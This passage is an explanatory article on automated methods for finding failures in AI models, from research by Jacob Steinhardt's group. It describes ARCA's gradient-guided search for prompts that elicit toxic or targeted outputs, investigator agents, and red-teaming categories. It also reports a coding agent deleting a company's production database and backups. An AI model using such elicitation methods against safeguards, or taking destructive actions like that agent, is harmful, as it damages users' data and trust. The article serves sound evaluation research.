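# Automatic discovery of model failures in Jacob Steinhardt's research group

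## Why search a model for failures automatically

Automatic failure discovery uses algorithms, often including an AI model, to find inputs on which another AI model goes wrong. It is part of AI evaluation, a field that relies heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions used to score models. Between 2022 and 2025, Erik Jones, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, published four methods for finding failures before users run into them. The methods work quite differently, but they all address the trouble evaluators have anticipating what a model will get wrong.

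### What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark score is the share of right answers on questions somebody thought to ask. Two models with the same score can fail on different questions, and the score doesn't measure how either model does on questions outside the benchmark.

A high benchmark score can also hide failures on the benchmark's own prompts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the paper also reports a stricter score that requires a model to be right consistently across repeated runs and across the variants. On that score the same five models averaged 85.8 percent. The lowest of the 12 models in the paper's main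 comparison got 18.6 percent, although it could solve nearly every family when one success in several tries was enough. Part of such a drop is expected from repetition alone, since four independent tries at 97 percent each all succeed about 89 percent of the time, but the stricter score is still the relevant one for a user who needs the right answer every time.

These figures are not error rates for everyday use, because a seed question got into the exam only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. The questions therefore lean towards known weak spots. To create the categories, the researchers began with widely shared social-media posts of models making silly mistakes, and sorted a pilot set of 500 prompts into narrow skills. This sorting lets them report that 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which an overall score would not show.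 But a kind of error that nobody had noticed and posted about had little chance of getting its own category.

Test sets are also usually too small to reveal rare failures reliably. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 queries, a test of 1,000 queries drawn from the same source has about a 1 percent chance of showing it, but a billion queries would produce it about 10,000 times. Making the test set ten times larger raises the chance of seeing the failure to only about 10 percent, which is a good reason to search for the bad inputs directly.

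### How a language model turns a prompt into an output

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, called the prompt, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, building the output one token at a time.

The simplest rule for picking is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, write the rule for the i-th output token as

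$$o_i = \underset{v \in \mathcal{V}}{\arg\max}\; p(v \mid x_1, \dots, x_m, o_1, \dots, o_{i-1}),$$

where the x's are the tokens of the prompt, the earlier o's are the output so far, and 𝒱 is the vocabulary. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.4 and "floor" 0.3, with the rest spread thinly over other words. Greedy decoding then yields "mat" on every run. Chatbots commonly draw the next token at random according to the probabilities instead, so "floor" would come up in about three runs out of ten. This is one reason why a model can pass a question and fail it a minute later. Greedy decoding suits someone hunting for failures because each prompt has exactly one output of a given length, and anybody with the same model can rerun the prompt and get the same failure.

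Inside the model, each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Some models also produce a single embedding for a whole sentence. Texts that a model treats alike have embeddings that lie close together, and the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert},$$

which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. This gives a cheap way to catch some errors. Many of the image generators of 2023 first converted the user's text into an embedding with a model called CLIP, and produced the picture from that. If CLIP gives two sentences nearly the same embedding, the generator has very little to tell them apart by, and an evaluator can learn this without generating a single picture.

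The last tool is the gradient. For any score that depends smoothly on a list of numbers, the gradient is a list of how fast the score rises when each number increases slightly. The score might be the probability that a model produces a certain output, and the numbers might be the prompt's embeddings. Developers use gradients in training to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A search for failures leaves the weights unchanged and uses gradients to decide how to change the input. But a prompt consists of whole tokens, with nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog", and the gradient describes only tiny changes. The searcher can therefore use it to choose promising token swaps, but has to run the model to find out whether they work.

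Computing gradients requires white-box access, meaning that the searcher has the model's weights. With black-box access, which is what the public gets with most commercial systems, the searcher can only send queries and see the outputs. White-box search can still help find failures in black-box models, because an input found by searching one model often makes another fail too, which researchers call transfer. Jones, Dragan and colleagues searched GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with public weights, and found that the resulting prompts often produced similar failures on the larger GPT-3.

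### Single failures and patterns of failure

If someone asks an image generator for "a table with a few cups" and then for "a table with many cups", and gets much the same picture both times, at least one of the pictures is wrong. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) give this example in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*. They call it an individual failure, meaning a particular input or pair of inputs on which the system errs. A systematic failure is a pattern that can be described in words and used to produce new cases. Here the pattern might be "the system does not distinguish between quantifiers such as few, some and many". Anyone can use this description to write many more pairs, about books on a shelf or people on a beach, and test them.

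A developer who knows of one bad pair can patch that pair, but a developer who has a description of the pattern can tell roughly how far the problem extends and make predictions that could turn out false. Steinhardt explains this in *Community Perspective*, an interview for the AI2050 research fellowship programme. If a vision model handles spatial relations badly, it should also do badly at telling which side of a lane marker a car is on. Confirming that prediction gives better grounds for thinking that the failure is general. Steinhardt accepts a comparison with ordinary science, where researchers collect data, form hypotheses and then check them.

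### Earlier ways of finding failures

People can simply write test prompts by hand. This works for errors they already suspect. But the inputs that trigger a failure can be counterintuitive, as Jones, Dragan and colleagues note, and then a person may try for a long time without hitting one. Templates, sentences with slots to fill in, make the writing cheaper, since one template yields as many prompts as there are words for the slots. All of them are variations on a single idea, though, and testing for a different behaviour means designing a different template. (The 2023 paper puts Jones and Steinhardt's own study of the year before in this class.)

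Scraping takes prompts from existing text, so researchers don't have to think of them. Gehman and colleagues (2020) searched a large collection of text for passages that came just before toxic content and gave these passages to language models, which often continued them with something toxic. The failures that scraping can find depend on what the text contains. Jones, Dragan and colleagues worry about actions such as wiping a bank account, which are rare in the text that models learn from and very harmful if a deployed system performs them.

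Perez and colleagues (2022) automated the writing of prompts by fine-tuning a language model (training it further) to produce ones that drew toxic replies from a second model. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, judged whether the replies were toxic. The prompts read naturally because a language model wrote them. Jones, Dragan and colleagues call this the closest work to their own, and argue that their search needs far less computation and can find rarer, more specific behaviours. Their experiments used two other search algorithms as baselines, so this argument rests more on the methods' design than on measurement. The approach of Perez and colleagues also requires someone to name the unwanted behaviour beforehand, and it returns individual failures in which a person still has to find the pattern.

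Some researchers also studied patterns by guessing at a systematic failure, such as a stereotype, and then showing that models had it. Others built tools that find groups of data on which a classifier does badly and then choose a description for each group. Tong and colleagues say their method differs from these tools because it doesn't need correct labels for the data and it generates candidate descriptions, while the tools test descriptions that someone has defined in advance.

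### The people and the four methods

Steinhardt is an associate professor of statistics at Berkeley and the co-founder and chief executive of Transluce, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that builds open tools for understanding and testing AI systems. Jones was Steinhardt's doctoral student when the series began, and by February 2025 he was listed at Anthropic on the paper about rare behaviours. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Erik JONES* (2025) also lists him as a researcher there. Their co-authors on the four methods were Shengbang Tong, Anca Dragan and Arjun Patrawala, all at Berkeley when the papers came out, and Aditi Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon University.

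In the 2022 study, Jones and Steinhardt used known biases in human thinking as guesses about how code-writing models fail, and built tests from them. ARCA, from their 2023 paper with Dragan and Raghunathan, searches token by token for a prompt and an output that together match a behaviour the user has specified as a formula. MultiMon, from Tong and colleagues, collects pairs of sentences that CLIP treats as the same although their meanings differ, then has a language model describe the patterns and write new examples. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) introduced TED, which looks for words whose effect on a model's writing differs from what people expect. For instance, asking Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, for an "enthusiastic" article tended to make the article dishonest.

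Jones, Dragan and colleagues call this sort of work auditing, which means searching a fixed model for inputs that lead to unwanted behaviour.

### Scalable evaluation

Tong and colleagues end their paper by calling for scalable evaluation systems that improve naturally through existing scaling trends and are not limited by human ingenuity. They argue that people find outputs such as videos, proteins and code slow and difficult to judge, and that these outputs can be wrong in ways that are hard to predict. They write that, as models improve, there may come a point where only machines can anticipate, detect and repair the failures.

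Both conditions can be tested. If the first holds, replacing only the procedure's language model with a stronger one should yield more failures or better descriptions of them. The second requires a method to find failures that its designers had not listed beforehand.

Steinhardt argues in the AI2050 interview that an AI system can examine a more capable one because the examiner needs only a narrow skill. For example, there is plenty of data on what the neurons of a large network represent, and a small model trained only to describe them can do so where a general chatbot does badly. This seems plausible for tasks where someone can check the answers. It is less convincing where the examiner shares the fault it is supposed to find. The TED paper describes such a case, in which an AI judge might rate a dishonest text as enthusiastic, and training on its ratings would then reinforce the error.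 Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt conclude that people should stay involved, but by comparing abstract properties instead of grading outputs one at a time.

That is in slight tension with the second condition, and all four methods need some human input. The 2022 study takes its hypotheses from psychology, ARCA needs a formula for the unwanted behaviour, and MultiMon's user picks the corpus. TED uses human judgments about which words should go together, though the researchers also tried a language model as a cheaper, less faithful substitute.

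## Testing code models for errors that resemble human biases

Psychologists have documented many ways in which human judgement goes wrong, and these can suggest faults to look for in a model. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) used four of these as hypotheses about models that write computer code.

The researchers first use a human bias to guess an error the model might make. Next they change ordinary prompts in a way that should trigger the error but leaves the task nearly the same, and measure how far accuracy falls. Finally, they check the output for signs of the predicted error, such as a line copied from the wrong place.

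Without this last check, a fall in accuracy would be hard to interpret. Almost any odd addition to a prompt might confuse a model, and a lower score doesn't show what kind of confusion occurred. If the model also starts producing an output that the researchers specified in advance and that it otherwise almost never produces, they have evidence of a systematic failure.

Code suits the method because a program either passes its tests or doesn't, so nobody has to judge the quality of the output. But code generation is also open-ended, which makes its errors harder to categorise than a classifier's, which fit in a small table of true and predicted labels. A model can write the same mistake, such as deleting every file, in many ways, so the researchers chose errors they could recognise in the output.

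They mainly tested Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs from English descriptions. They also ran some of the tests on CodeGen, a smaller model from Salesforce. They used greedy decoding for both models. The method needs only black-box access.

### An irrelevant function in front of the problem

The framing effect is a shift in people's choices when the same options are worded differently. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two treatments for a disease that threatened 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Only 28 percent chose the gamble. When the same treatments were described in terms of deaths (400 die for certain, or a two-in-three chance that all 600 die), 78 percent chose it.

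Jones and Steinhardt took from this the broader idea that irrelevant features of a prompt can determine the answer. The analogy is loose, since they didn't reword anything. They used HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function, with its name and inputs, and a docstring that describes in English what the function should do. Before each problem, they placed the opening of another, randomly chosen problem, followed by one useless line instead of a solution. In one example, the first function should add two numbers but only prints "Hello world". Codex then had to write a function that joins strings, and the function it wrote also printed "Hello world", although Codex solved the problem correctly without the first function in the prompt.

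The researchers tried five useless lines. The table gives the percentage of problems solved and the percentage of outputs that contained the line word for word.

| Useless line | Codex: solved | Codex: copied | CodeGen: solved | CodeGen: copied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original prompt) | 32.9 | 4.5 on average | 25.6 | 0.0 on average |
| `raise NotImplementedError` | 2.4 | 91.7 | 1.5 | 79.3 |
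| `pass` | 3.0 | 92.7 | 2.1 | 78.7 |
| `assert False` | 3.3 | 92.7 | 4.2 | 72.6 |
| `return False` | 4.9 | 65.6 | 3.6 | 64.6 |
| `print("Hello world!")` | 10.6 | 62.2 | 11.0 | 58.2 |

In the worst case, Codex went from solving 54 problems to solving 4. Averaged over the five lines, it copied the useless line 81 percent of the time. The 4.5 percent in the first row is how often the same lines appeared in its answers to the original prompts. Most of these were `pass` and `return False`, which also occur in normal programs. `assert False` never appeared in those answers but appeared in over nine out of ten answers to the modified prompts, so it's hard to attribute the failures to general confusion. Codex even copied `return False` into functions whose first line specified a different return type.

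### Half-right solutions, common code and misleading names

Anchoring is the failure to move far enough from a starting value. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people whether the share of African countries in the UN was above or below a starting figure, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent for people given a starting figure of 10 percent, and 45 percent for those given 65 percent.

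For Codex, the starting value was a faulty solution. The researchers took the first few lines of a correct program, added lines that spoiled it (for example, a loop that prints every input), and put this faulty function before the real problem. They then gave Codex the same correct opening lines to continue from. The faulty function lowered accuracy from 47.2 to 29.9 percent with one correct line, and from 70.2 to 57.4 percent with eight. The loop appeared in 32 to 61 percent of the solutions. Codex copied the whole function less often, so many programs mixed the correct solution with the faulty one. Giving the two functions different names made little difference. But when the faulty function contained no correct lines, accuracy didn't fall (34.1 percent with it, 32.9 without).

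The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily it comes to mind. For example, people tend to say, wrongly, that more words begin with "k" than have it as their third letter. Jones and Steinhardt guessed that Codex would similarly write a common program in place of a rarer, related one. They conjectured that programmers more often square numbers and then add them than add and then square, though they didn't count how often each occurs in the training data. They tested 12 pairs of operations in both orders. Codex was correct on 6 pairs in the supposedly common order and 2 in the other. Where reversing the order led to an error, 75 percent of the outputs were the program for the common order.

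As a control, they replaced the instruction with a description placed under the function's first line, which looks more like code on GitHub. Accuracy was then 54.1 percent, and swaps to the common order made up only 27.2 percent of the errors. No swap went the other way. The bias had the same direction with this wording but was much smaller, though with 12 pairs neither figure is precise.

Attribute substitution means answering an easier question than the one posed. Someone asked how likely a candidate is to get tenure may instead judge how impressive the candidate's job talk was. To test Codex for this error, the researchers started with tasks it had already solved, so its baseline accuracy was 100 percent. They then gave it 90 requests in which the function's name contradicted its description, such as a function that sums its inputs but is named `product_plus_2`. Accuracy fell to about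 4.5 percent regardless of where the name appeared in the prompt, and between 52 and 80 percent of the programs did what the name suggested.

### Deleting the wrong files

Jones and Steinhardt also used attribute substitution to look for errors that do lasting damage. They asked Codex for a program that deletes all files that import every package (library of ready-made code) on a list. They expected Codex to simplify the condition when the list grew, and to delete files that import any one of the packages, or just the first.

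They drew the names from ten common Python packages, wrote ten prompts for each list length from one to six, and graded the programs by hand. When the list had one or two packages, Codex wrote correct programs for 90 percent of prompts. With three or more, at least 80 percent of the programs would have deleted files they shouldn't. Most of these programs deleted a file if it contained any of the packages, and the share that checked only for the first package grew as the list got longer.

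The longer list may have caused the jump, but the prompts' wording also changed at that point, from "both" for two packages to "all of" for three or more. Using "all of" throughout would have shown whether the list's length was the cause. When the researchers moved the description below the function's first line, as they had in the availability control, many dangerous programs remained, alongside more harmless failures such as endless lists of imports.

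Coding agents have since destroyed real data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent that wiped a rental-software company's data after misinterpreting a routine task. This failure may not have had the same cause as the errors that resemble human biases.

### GPT-3 on the psychologists' own questions

The researchers also gave GPT-3 questions that psychologists had used on people. To test for anchoring, they asked about 14 of the 15 quantities in a 1995 study by Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman, such as the length of the Mississippi. They stated a bound 20 or 50 percent above or below the true value before each question.

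This is the weakest experiment in the paper. On average, 41 percent of the outputs were gibberish. The percentages work out to 20 estimates that moved towards the anchor and 6 that moved away, out of 56. When GPT-3 updated its estimate, it gave the anchor itself 67 percent of the time, so it may have just copied a number from the prompt.

The replication of the disease problem is more robust because it used 704 prompts that varied the number of people and the odds, and swapped the order and labels of the options. When the chance of saving everyone was below one half, GPT-3 chose the gamble 11.3 percent of the time when the options described lives saved and 60.0 percent when they described deaths. Above one half, it mostly gambled with both wordings (84.4 and 93.8 percent). The original study used only a one-in-three chance, so it doesn't show whether people would do the same at higher odds.

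### Likely code and wrong code

A model like Codex learns to predict what comes next in existing code. If the first function in a file is an unfinished stub, the next may well be one too, so copying `pass` is a good prediction. Jones and Steinhardt acknowledge this and add that programs on GitHub may match their names more often than their descriptions, which would explain the results with contradictory names. They argue that the tests still expose a qualitative error, whichever behaviour one regards as correct, and that such errors are worth documenting because code can be highly likely without being what the user wants.

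This is a good reply for someone who wanted a working program. It doesn't support the stronger reading, in which Codex tries to solve the problem and the irrelevant function disturbs its reasoning. The study's results somewhat favor the explanation that Codex was continuing a pattern. A useless function with a docstring, laid out just like the problem that followed, cut accuracy to 10.6 percent or less. The faulty function with no correct lines was also useless but had no docstring, and it didn't reduce accuracy. The two functions differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

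Models also reproduce likely mistakes when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. For each of 546 known bugs in real Java code, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven models the code up to the point where a programmer had made the error. Of the bugs the models then wrote, 44 percent were identical to the historical one, and for GPT-4o 83 percent were. The models may have memorised the faulty version, or the mistake may be a natural one to make at that point in the program.

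In this research, "bias" means a pattern in a model's answers. Jones and Steinhardt say they borrow this approach from Tversky and Kahneman, who inferred biases from people's answers to carefully designed questions without observing the mental process behind them. A model that drifts towards an anchor may therefore do so for different reasons than people do.

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut and prompts that warned against it, and found directions in the activity that separated the two. Shifting the activity along these directions while the models ran cut the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 percent, but when the target was biases of judgement, it also lowered Qwen's scores on other benchmarks by up to 19 percentage points. The prompts stated outright whether to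 trust the shortcut, so the directions might partly reflect how a model handles that advice.

### Biases in newer models

Codex and the 2022 version of GPT-3 are obsolete, so their exact error rates are a poor guide to current systems. In the closest newer test on code, *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict what short programs would output. They added false comments, misleading print statements or dead code to the programs, none of which changed the result. Seventeen models lost 23 percent of their accuracy on average, or 14 percent if they reasoned step by step first. Codex had lost about 85 percent of its accuracy in the framing experiment, but the tasks differ too much for the gap to measure progress.

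The clutter mostly did not affect models trained to reason at length, except when a comment gave OpenAI's o3-mini a plausible but false hint about the answer. Its score on the harder set of problems then fell by 20 percentage points at its low reasoning setting and by 28 at its high one. DeepSeek-R1's score fell by less than one point on the same problems.

Results on questions of judgement depend heavily on how researchers score the answers. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, collected 2.8 million responses from 45 models and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of cases. Larger models tended to give fewer such answers. The measure counts every answer that fits the bias, including those a model would give without anything to trigger it, so these figures probably overstate the trigger's effect.

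Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli (2026), in *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering*, avoid this problem by pairing each software-engineering dilemma with a version that differs only in its biased wording. The wording changed the decision in 5.9 percent of cases for anchoring and 35.3 percent for hindsight bias (seeing past events as more predictable than they were). Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce this sensitivity to wording, but having the model state the relevant engineering practices before answering cut it by about half. The researchers tested only small or cheap models.

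Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, also used pairs, with seven models that included GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and kept track of the direction of each shift. The score is

$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1},$$

where μ_T and μ_C are the average option numbers a model chose with and without the biasing element, n is the number of options, and k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. Anchoring came out at +0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-option scale. Framing came out at −0.336, so the models reacted to the wording by moving the opposite way from people. Of the six biases, only anchoring ran in the human direction. There were just five scenarios per bias, but the framing reversal was statistically reliable.

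More reasoning didn't reliably shrink the biases, although some models did little reasoning. GPT-5.1 averaged under 120 tokens of it at every setting. Other studies of anchoring have had mixed results with stronger models. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites Takenami and colleagues (2025), who saw less anchoring in reasoning models that negotiated prices, and Lou and Sun (2026), who found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were told to ignore the anchor.

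Kraishan's reversed framing effect is a problem for a method that begins with human biases, because a tester who checks only whether a model shifts as people do would miss a model that is sensitive to wording in the opposite direction. In the 2022 study, people had to think of the error, design the change to the prompt and decide what would count as evidence of the error. Only the testing was automated, and even there the researchers graded the file deletions by hand. Jones and Steinhardt accept that models may fail in ways that no familiar system does, and they call for methods that don't depend on an analogy to one. ARCA, from 2023, needs no hypothesis about what causes an error.

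## Searching for prompts that trigger a chosen behaviour (ARCA)

ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent), the search algorithm from Jones, Dragan and colleagues, requires the user to express the unwanted behaviour as a formula, which is harder than it sounds.

### The formula and the constraint

The auditing objective, φ(x, o), scores a prompt x and an output o together. To find prompts that make a model name a particular US senator, the objective can be 1 if the output is exactly that name and 0 otherwise. To find prompts that make a model switch languages, it can add a score for how French the prompt is to a score for how English the output is.

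A high score is useless unless the model really produces o when it gets x. If f(x) is the model's greedy completion of x, the problem is

$$\max_{x,\,o}\; \phi(x,o) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = o.$$

Very few pairs meet this constraint, and there is no partial credit, so a search can't tell whether a near miss is getting nearer. The researchers therefore drop the constraint and reward the search for making the output probable:

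$$\max_{x,\,o}\; \phi(x,o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x).$$

Here p(o | x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole output, and λ sets how much it counts.

If this probability is above one half, the pair is certain to meet the original constraint. The probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, none of which can exceed 1, so each token must also have a probability above one half. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75 give a product of 0.54. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it must produce this output. But it also picks a token with a probability of 0.2 if the next most probable token has 0.1, and the researchers often found valid pairs with a probability far below one half. ARCA checks each pair by running greedy decoding.

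ARCA changes both the prompt and the output during its search, although it could search over prompts alone because the prompt determines the greedy output. Changing the output lets ARCA move it towards the behaviour directly. This matters most for rare behaviours, where very few changes to the prompt bring the output visibly closer.

Someone with such a formula could also use it after release as a filter that blocks high-scoring outputs. Jones, Dragan and colleagues object that a filter's false alarms suppress harmless text, and that a model steering a car can't simply withhold its next instruction. False alarms do much less damage in an audit. An audit can also expose a type of failure when the formula detects only some instances of it, whereas a filter would let the other instances through.

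### Choosing one token

ARCA starts with random tokens in every position of the prompt and the output. It replaces one token at a time, keeping the others fixed, and looks for the replacement with the highest total score. After the last position it goes back to the first. It stops when the pair is valid and the objective passes a threshold, or after 50 rounds.

Finding the exact best replacement for one token would mean running the model once for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so one round over a three-token prompt and a three-token output would take about 300,000 runs. ARCA instead ranks the whole vocabulary with a fast estimate and computes the exact score only for the top 32 candidates.

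Suppose it is replacing the i-th token of an n-token output with a candidate v. The log-probability of the output splits into two parts:

$$\log p(o_{1:i-1}, v, o_{i+1:n} \mid x) = \log p(o_{1:i-1}, v \mid x) + \log p(o_{i+1:n} \mid x, o_{1:i-1}, v).$$

The first part measures how well v follows the text before it. One run of the model gives this exactly for all candidates, because a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The second part measures how well the rest of the output follows v, and computing it exactly would take a separate run for each candidate. ARCA estimates this part and the objective from gradients.

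Call the sum of these estimated terms g. If e_v is the embedding of v, the gradient at some other token w gives the approximation

$$g(v) \approx g(w) + (e_v - e_w)^{\top} \nabla g(w).$$

Only the product of e_v and the gradient depends on v, so a single matrix multiplication ranks the entire vocabulary. However, the approximation gets worse as v moves away from w, and the best replacement may be far from the current token. Earlier methods computed one gradient, at the current token, whereas ARCA averages the gradients at 32 random tokens, computed in one batch. The researchers conjecture that this reduces noise and gives better estimates for distant tokens.

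One update therefore takes about 65 runs of the model instead of 50,000, and 32 of those runs also include a gradient computation. For a token in the prompt, the formula has no exact part, because it doesn't include the probability of the prompt. When the output was fixed in advance, successful searches took between 2 and 12 seconds on average on a single GPU, depending on the output's length.

The split is necessary because an output token's embedding affects only the predictions that come after it. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to that embedding therefore doesn't reflect whether the token fits the text before it. For the last output token, this gradient is zero.

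### Tests on GPT-2 and GPT-J

Jones, Dragan and colleagues tested ARCA on a 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Both models were trained only to continue text, so the results don't show how well ARCA would work on a model further trained as a chatbot.

"Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization" compares ARCA with two existing algorithms. Like ARCA, AutoPrompt (Shin and colleagues, 2020) ranks tokens by estimated score and rescores the best ones, but it estimates the whole score from one gradient at the current token. GBDA (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) gives every position a probability distribution over the vocabulary, improves these distributions by gradient steps, and then picks the most probable token for each position.

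In the first test, the output was fixed and the algorithms searched only for a prompt, which could not share tokens with the output. The targets were comments of one to three tokens that at least half of human raters had found toxic. All three algorithms failed more often than they succeeded on the 592 three-token targets. Some of these targets may be impossible to produce with any prompt, so the researchers also calculated success rates on only the targets that at least one run of any algorithm had reached. On this measure, ARCA succeeded 58 percent of the time on GPT-2, AutoPrompt 29 percent and GBDA 4 percent. The comparison is fair because all three algorithms face the same targets, but 58 percent probably overestimates ARCA's success on reachable targets, since it excludes any that all three missed.

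When the output is fixed, the exact part of ARCA's estimate doesn't affect the ranking. ARCA and AutoPrompt then differ only in how they compute gradients, so averaging the gradients accounts for the doubled success rate.

The second test used the names of the 100 senators in office in October 2022. The researchers ran it once with any tokens allowed in the prompt. They also ran it with lowercase tokens only, because many of the nonsensical solutions were lists of capitalised words. The table gives the percentage of searches that succeeded, which was never above 5 percent for GBDA.

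| Model | Tokens allowed in the prompt | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | any | 72 | 58 |
| GPT-2 | lowercase only | 55 | 30 |
| GPT-J | any | 58 | 50 |
| GPT-J | lowercase only | 41 | 26 |

Some of the prompts exposed plain errors. GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas, and "Florida governor" with Rick Scott, who left office in 2019. Other results are harder to interpret, such as "Russia USPS chairman", which GPT-2 completed with Ed Markey. That prompt has no right answer, but the model has to continue it somehow, so the completion is weak evidence of what the model would tell someone who asked a real question.

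In the third test, the algorithms had to find the prompt and the output together. One task was to find a non-toxic prompt with a toxic completion. ARCA reliably found examples on both models, while AutoPrompt never found one. The researchers credit the exact part of the estimate, which lets ARCA choose output tokens that fit the text before them. Averaging could also have contributed, but it only doubled the success rate in the first test, so AutoPrompt's complete failure here supports their explanation. On a harder task, finding French or German prompts with English completions, ARCA succeeded less often and AutoPrompt again never succeeded.

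### Formulas that miss the point

The researchers first tried using neural toxicity classifiers in the objective. The search found prompt-output pairs that the classifiers scored highly for toxicity although they weren't toxic, because it optimised for high scores whether or not they were correct.

The researchers switched to scoring each token separately and adding up the results. Odd combinations of words are less likely to produce a misleading score this way, but the method ignores any meaning that comes from the combination. A prompt counted as non-toxic if every token had a toxicity score below 1 percent, but a sentence made of such tokens can still be insulting. In one example from the paper, the prompt calls a politician "disrespectful" before the model adds an insult, so the prompt is less innocent than a word-by-word score would suggest.

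The language task has the same problem. ARCA found that GPT-2 continued "estchef tenant" with "in the city", and "faire affluent lieu versdu" with "is of the poor". These prompts score as French, but they aren't French sentences, and "chef", "tenant", "affluent" and "lieu" are also English words. GPT-2 may have continued the prompts in English because they looked like English. The researchers concede that some of the prompts are ungrammatical, but still count them as cases where the language changes abruptly. A formula that scored whole sentences would test for such changes better, if someone could write one that the search didn't exploit.

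### Prompts that people might write

Without further constraints, the prompts are often gibberish. One that the researchers picked at random from the GPT-J results was "to little downright". They got more readable prompts by adding a term that favours probable prompts, and by requiring prompts to start with set words, such as "She said". Prompts found on GPT-J were more natural than those found on GPT-2, judging by the probability GPT-3 assigned them. This suggests that better models yield more natural prompts. But the researchers still have to run a new search for each target.

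In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), Li, Chowdhury, Steinhardt and colleagues trained a model to search for prompts. They collected ordinary prompts and the target model's responses, and trained this "investigator" to predict the prompt from the response. They then trained it to prefer prompts that made the desired response more probable, and in later rounds penalised approaches it had already used. The investigator can write prompts for new target responses without a new optimisation. Its prompts are mostly readable, like those from Perez and colleagues' model, but unlike that model it isn't limited to one behaviour.

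The investigator got Llama 3.1 8B to support the false claim for 85 percent of 3,600 common misconceptions, and to show the described behaviour for 81 percent of 3,804 descriptions of disordered behaviour taken from a psychiatric manual. An attempt counted as a success if the best of 25 prompts worked. An investigator with only the first stage of training reached 82 and 76 percent, so the later stages added little.

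The same Llama model also judged the responses, and some of its verdicts are debatable. In one case, the prompt was a dramatic first-person account of turning into a vampire. The model played along, and its response was counted as support for the claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires, though a reader would probably call it fiction. Another case was a real error from a natural question. When the investigator asked which cues matadors use to provoke a bull, the model answered that the cape's colour stimulates the animal.

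Transluce, Steinhardt's lab, has continued this work. Its propensity bound is a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's responses satisfy a plain-language description, according to the lab's summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) catalogued more than 1,300 behavioural patterns that they had elicited automatically.

Jones has also moved away from single prompts. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), including Jones, searched for categories of user queries that lead a model to violate its developer's description of how it should behave. They object to prompt optimisation because it finds strings that real users are unlikely to type. A category is general enough to occur in real use and, like the patterns MultiMon returns, covers many prompts.

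### When the search finds nothing

If ARCA finds no prompt for a behaviour, such a prompt may not exist, or the search may have missed it. Jones, Dragan and colleagues leave open the problem of proving that a model lacks a failure. A more recent comparison shows that results can depend heavily on the search method. Bloom, a tool from Anthropic, generates test scenarios for a chosen behaviour and reports how often a model shows it. *BLOOM-WILT* describes a version whose auditing model revises its strategy after seeing earlier results. This version elicited more of the behaviour in 30 of 32 settings and changed which models ranked as safest.

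A successful search can also mislead. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues point out that an optimiser may find cases too rare ever to come up in practice. They instead sample realistic queries and use them to estimate how bad the worst query would be in a much larger sample.

For each query, they estimate the probability p that the model's response shows the behaviour. A query that gets a harmless answer today may have a p of one in a thousand, so this reveals more than a single pass or fail. They convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. If Q(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n

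$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b,$$

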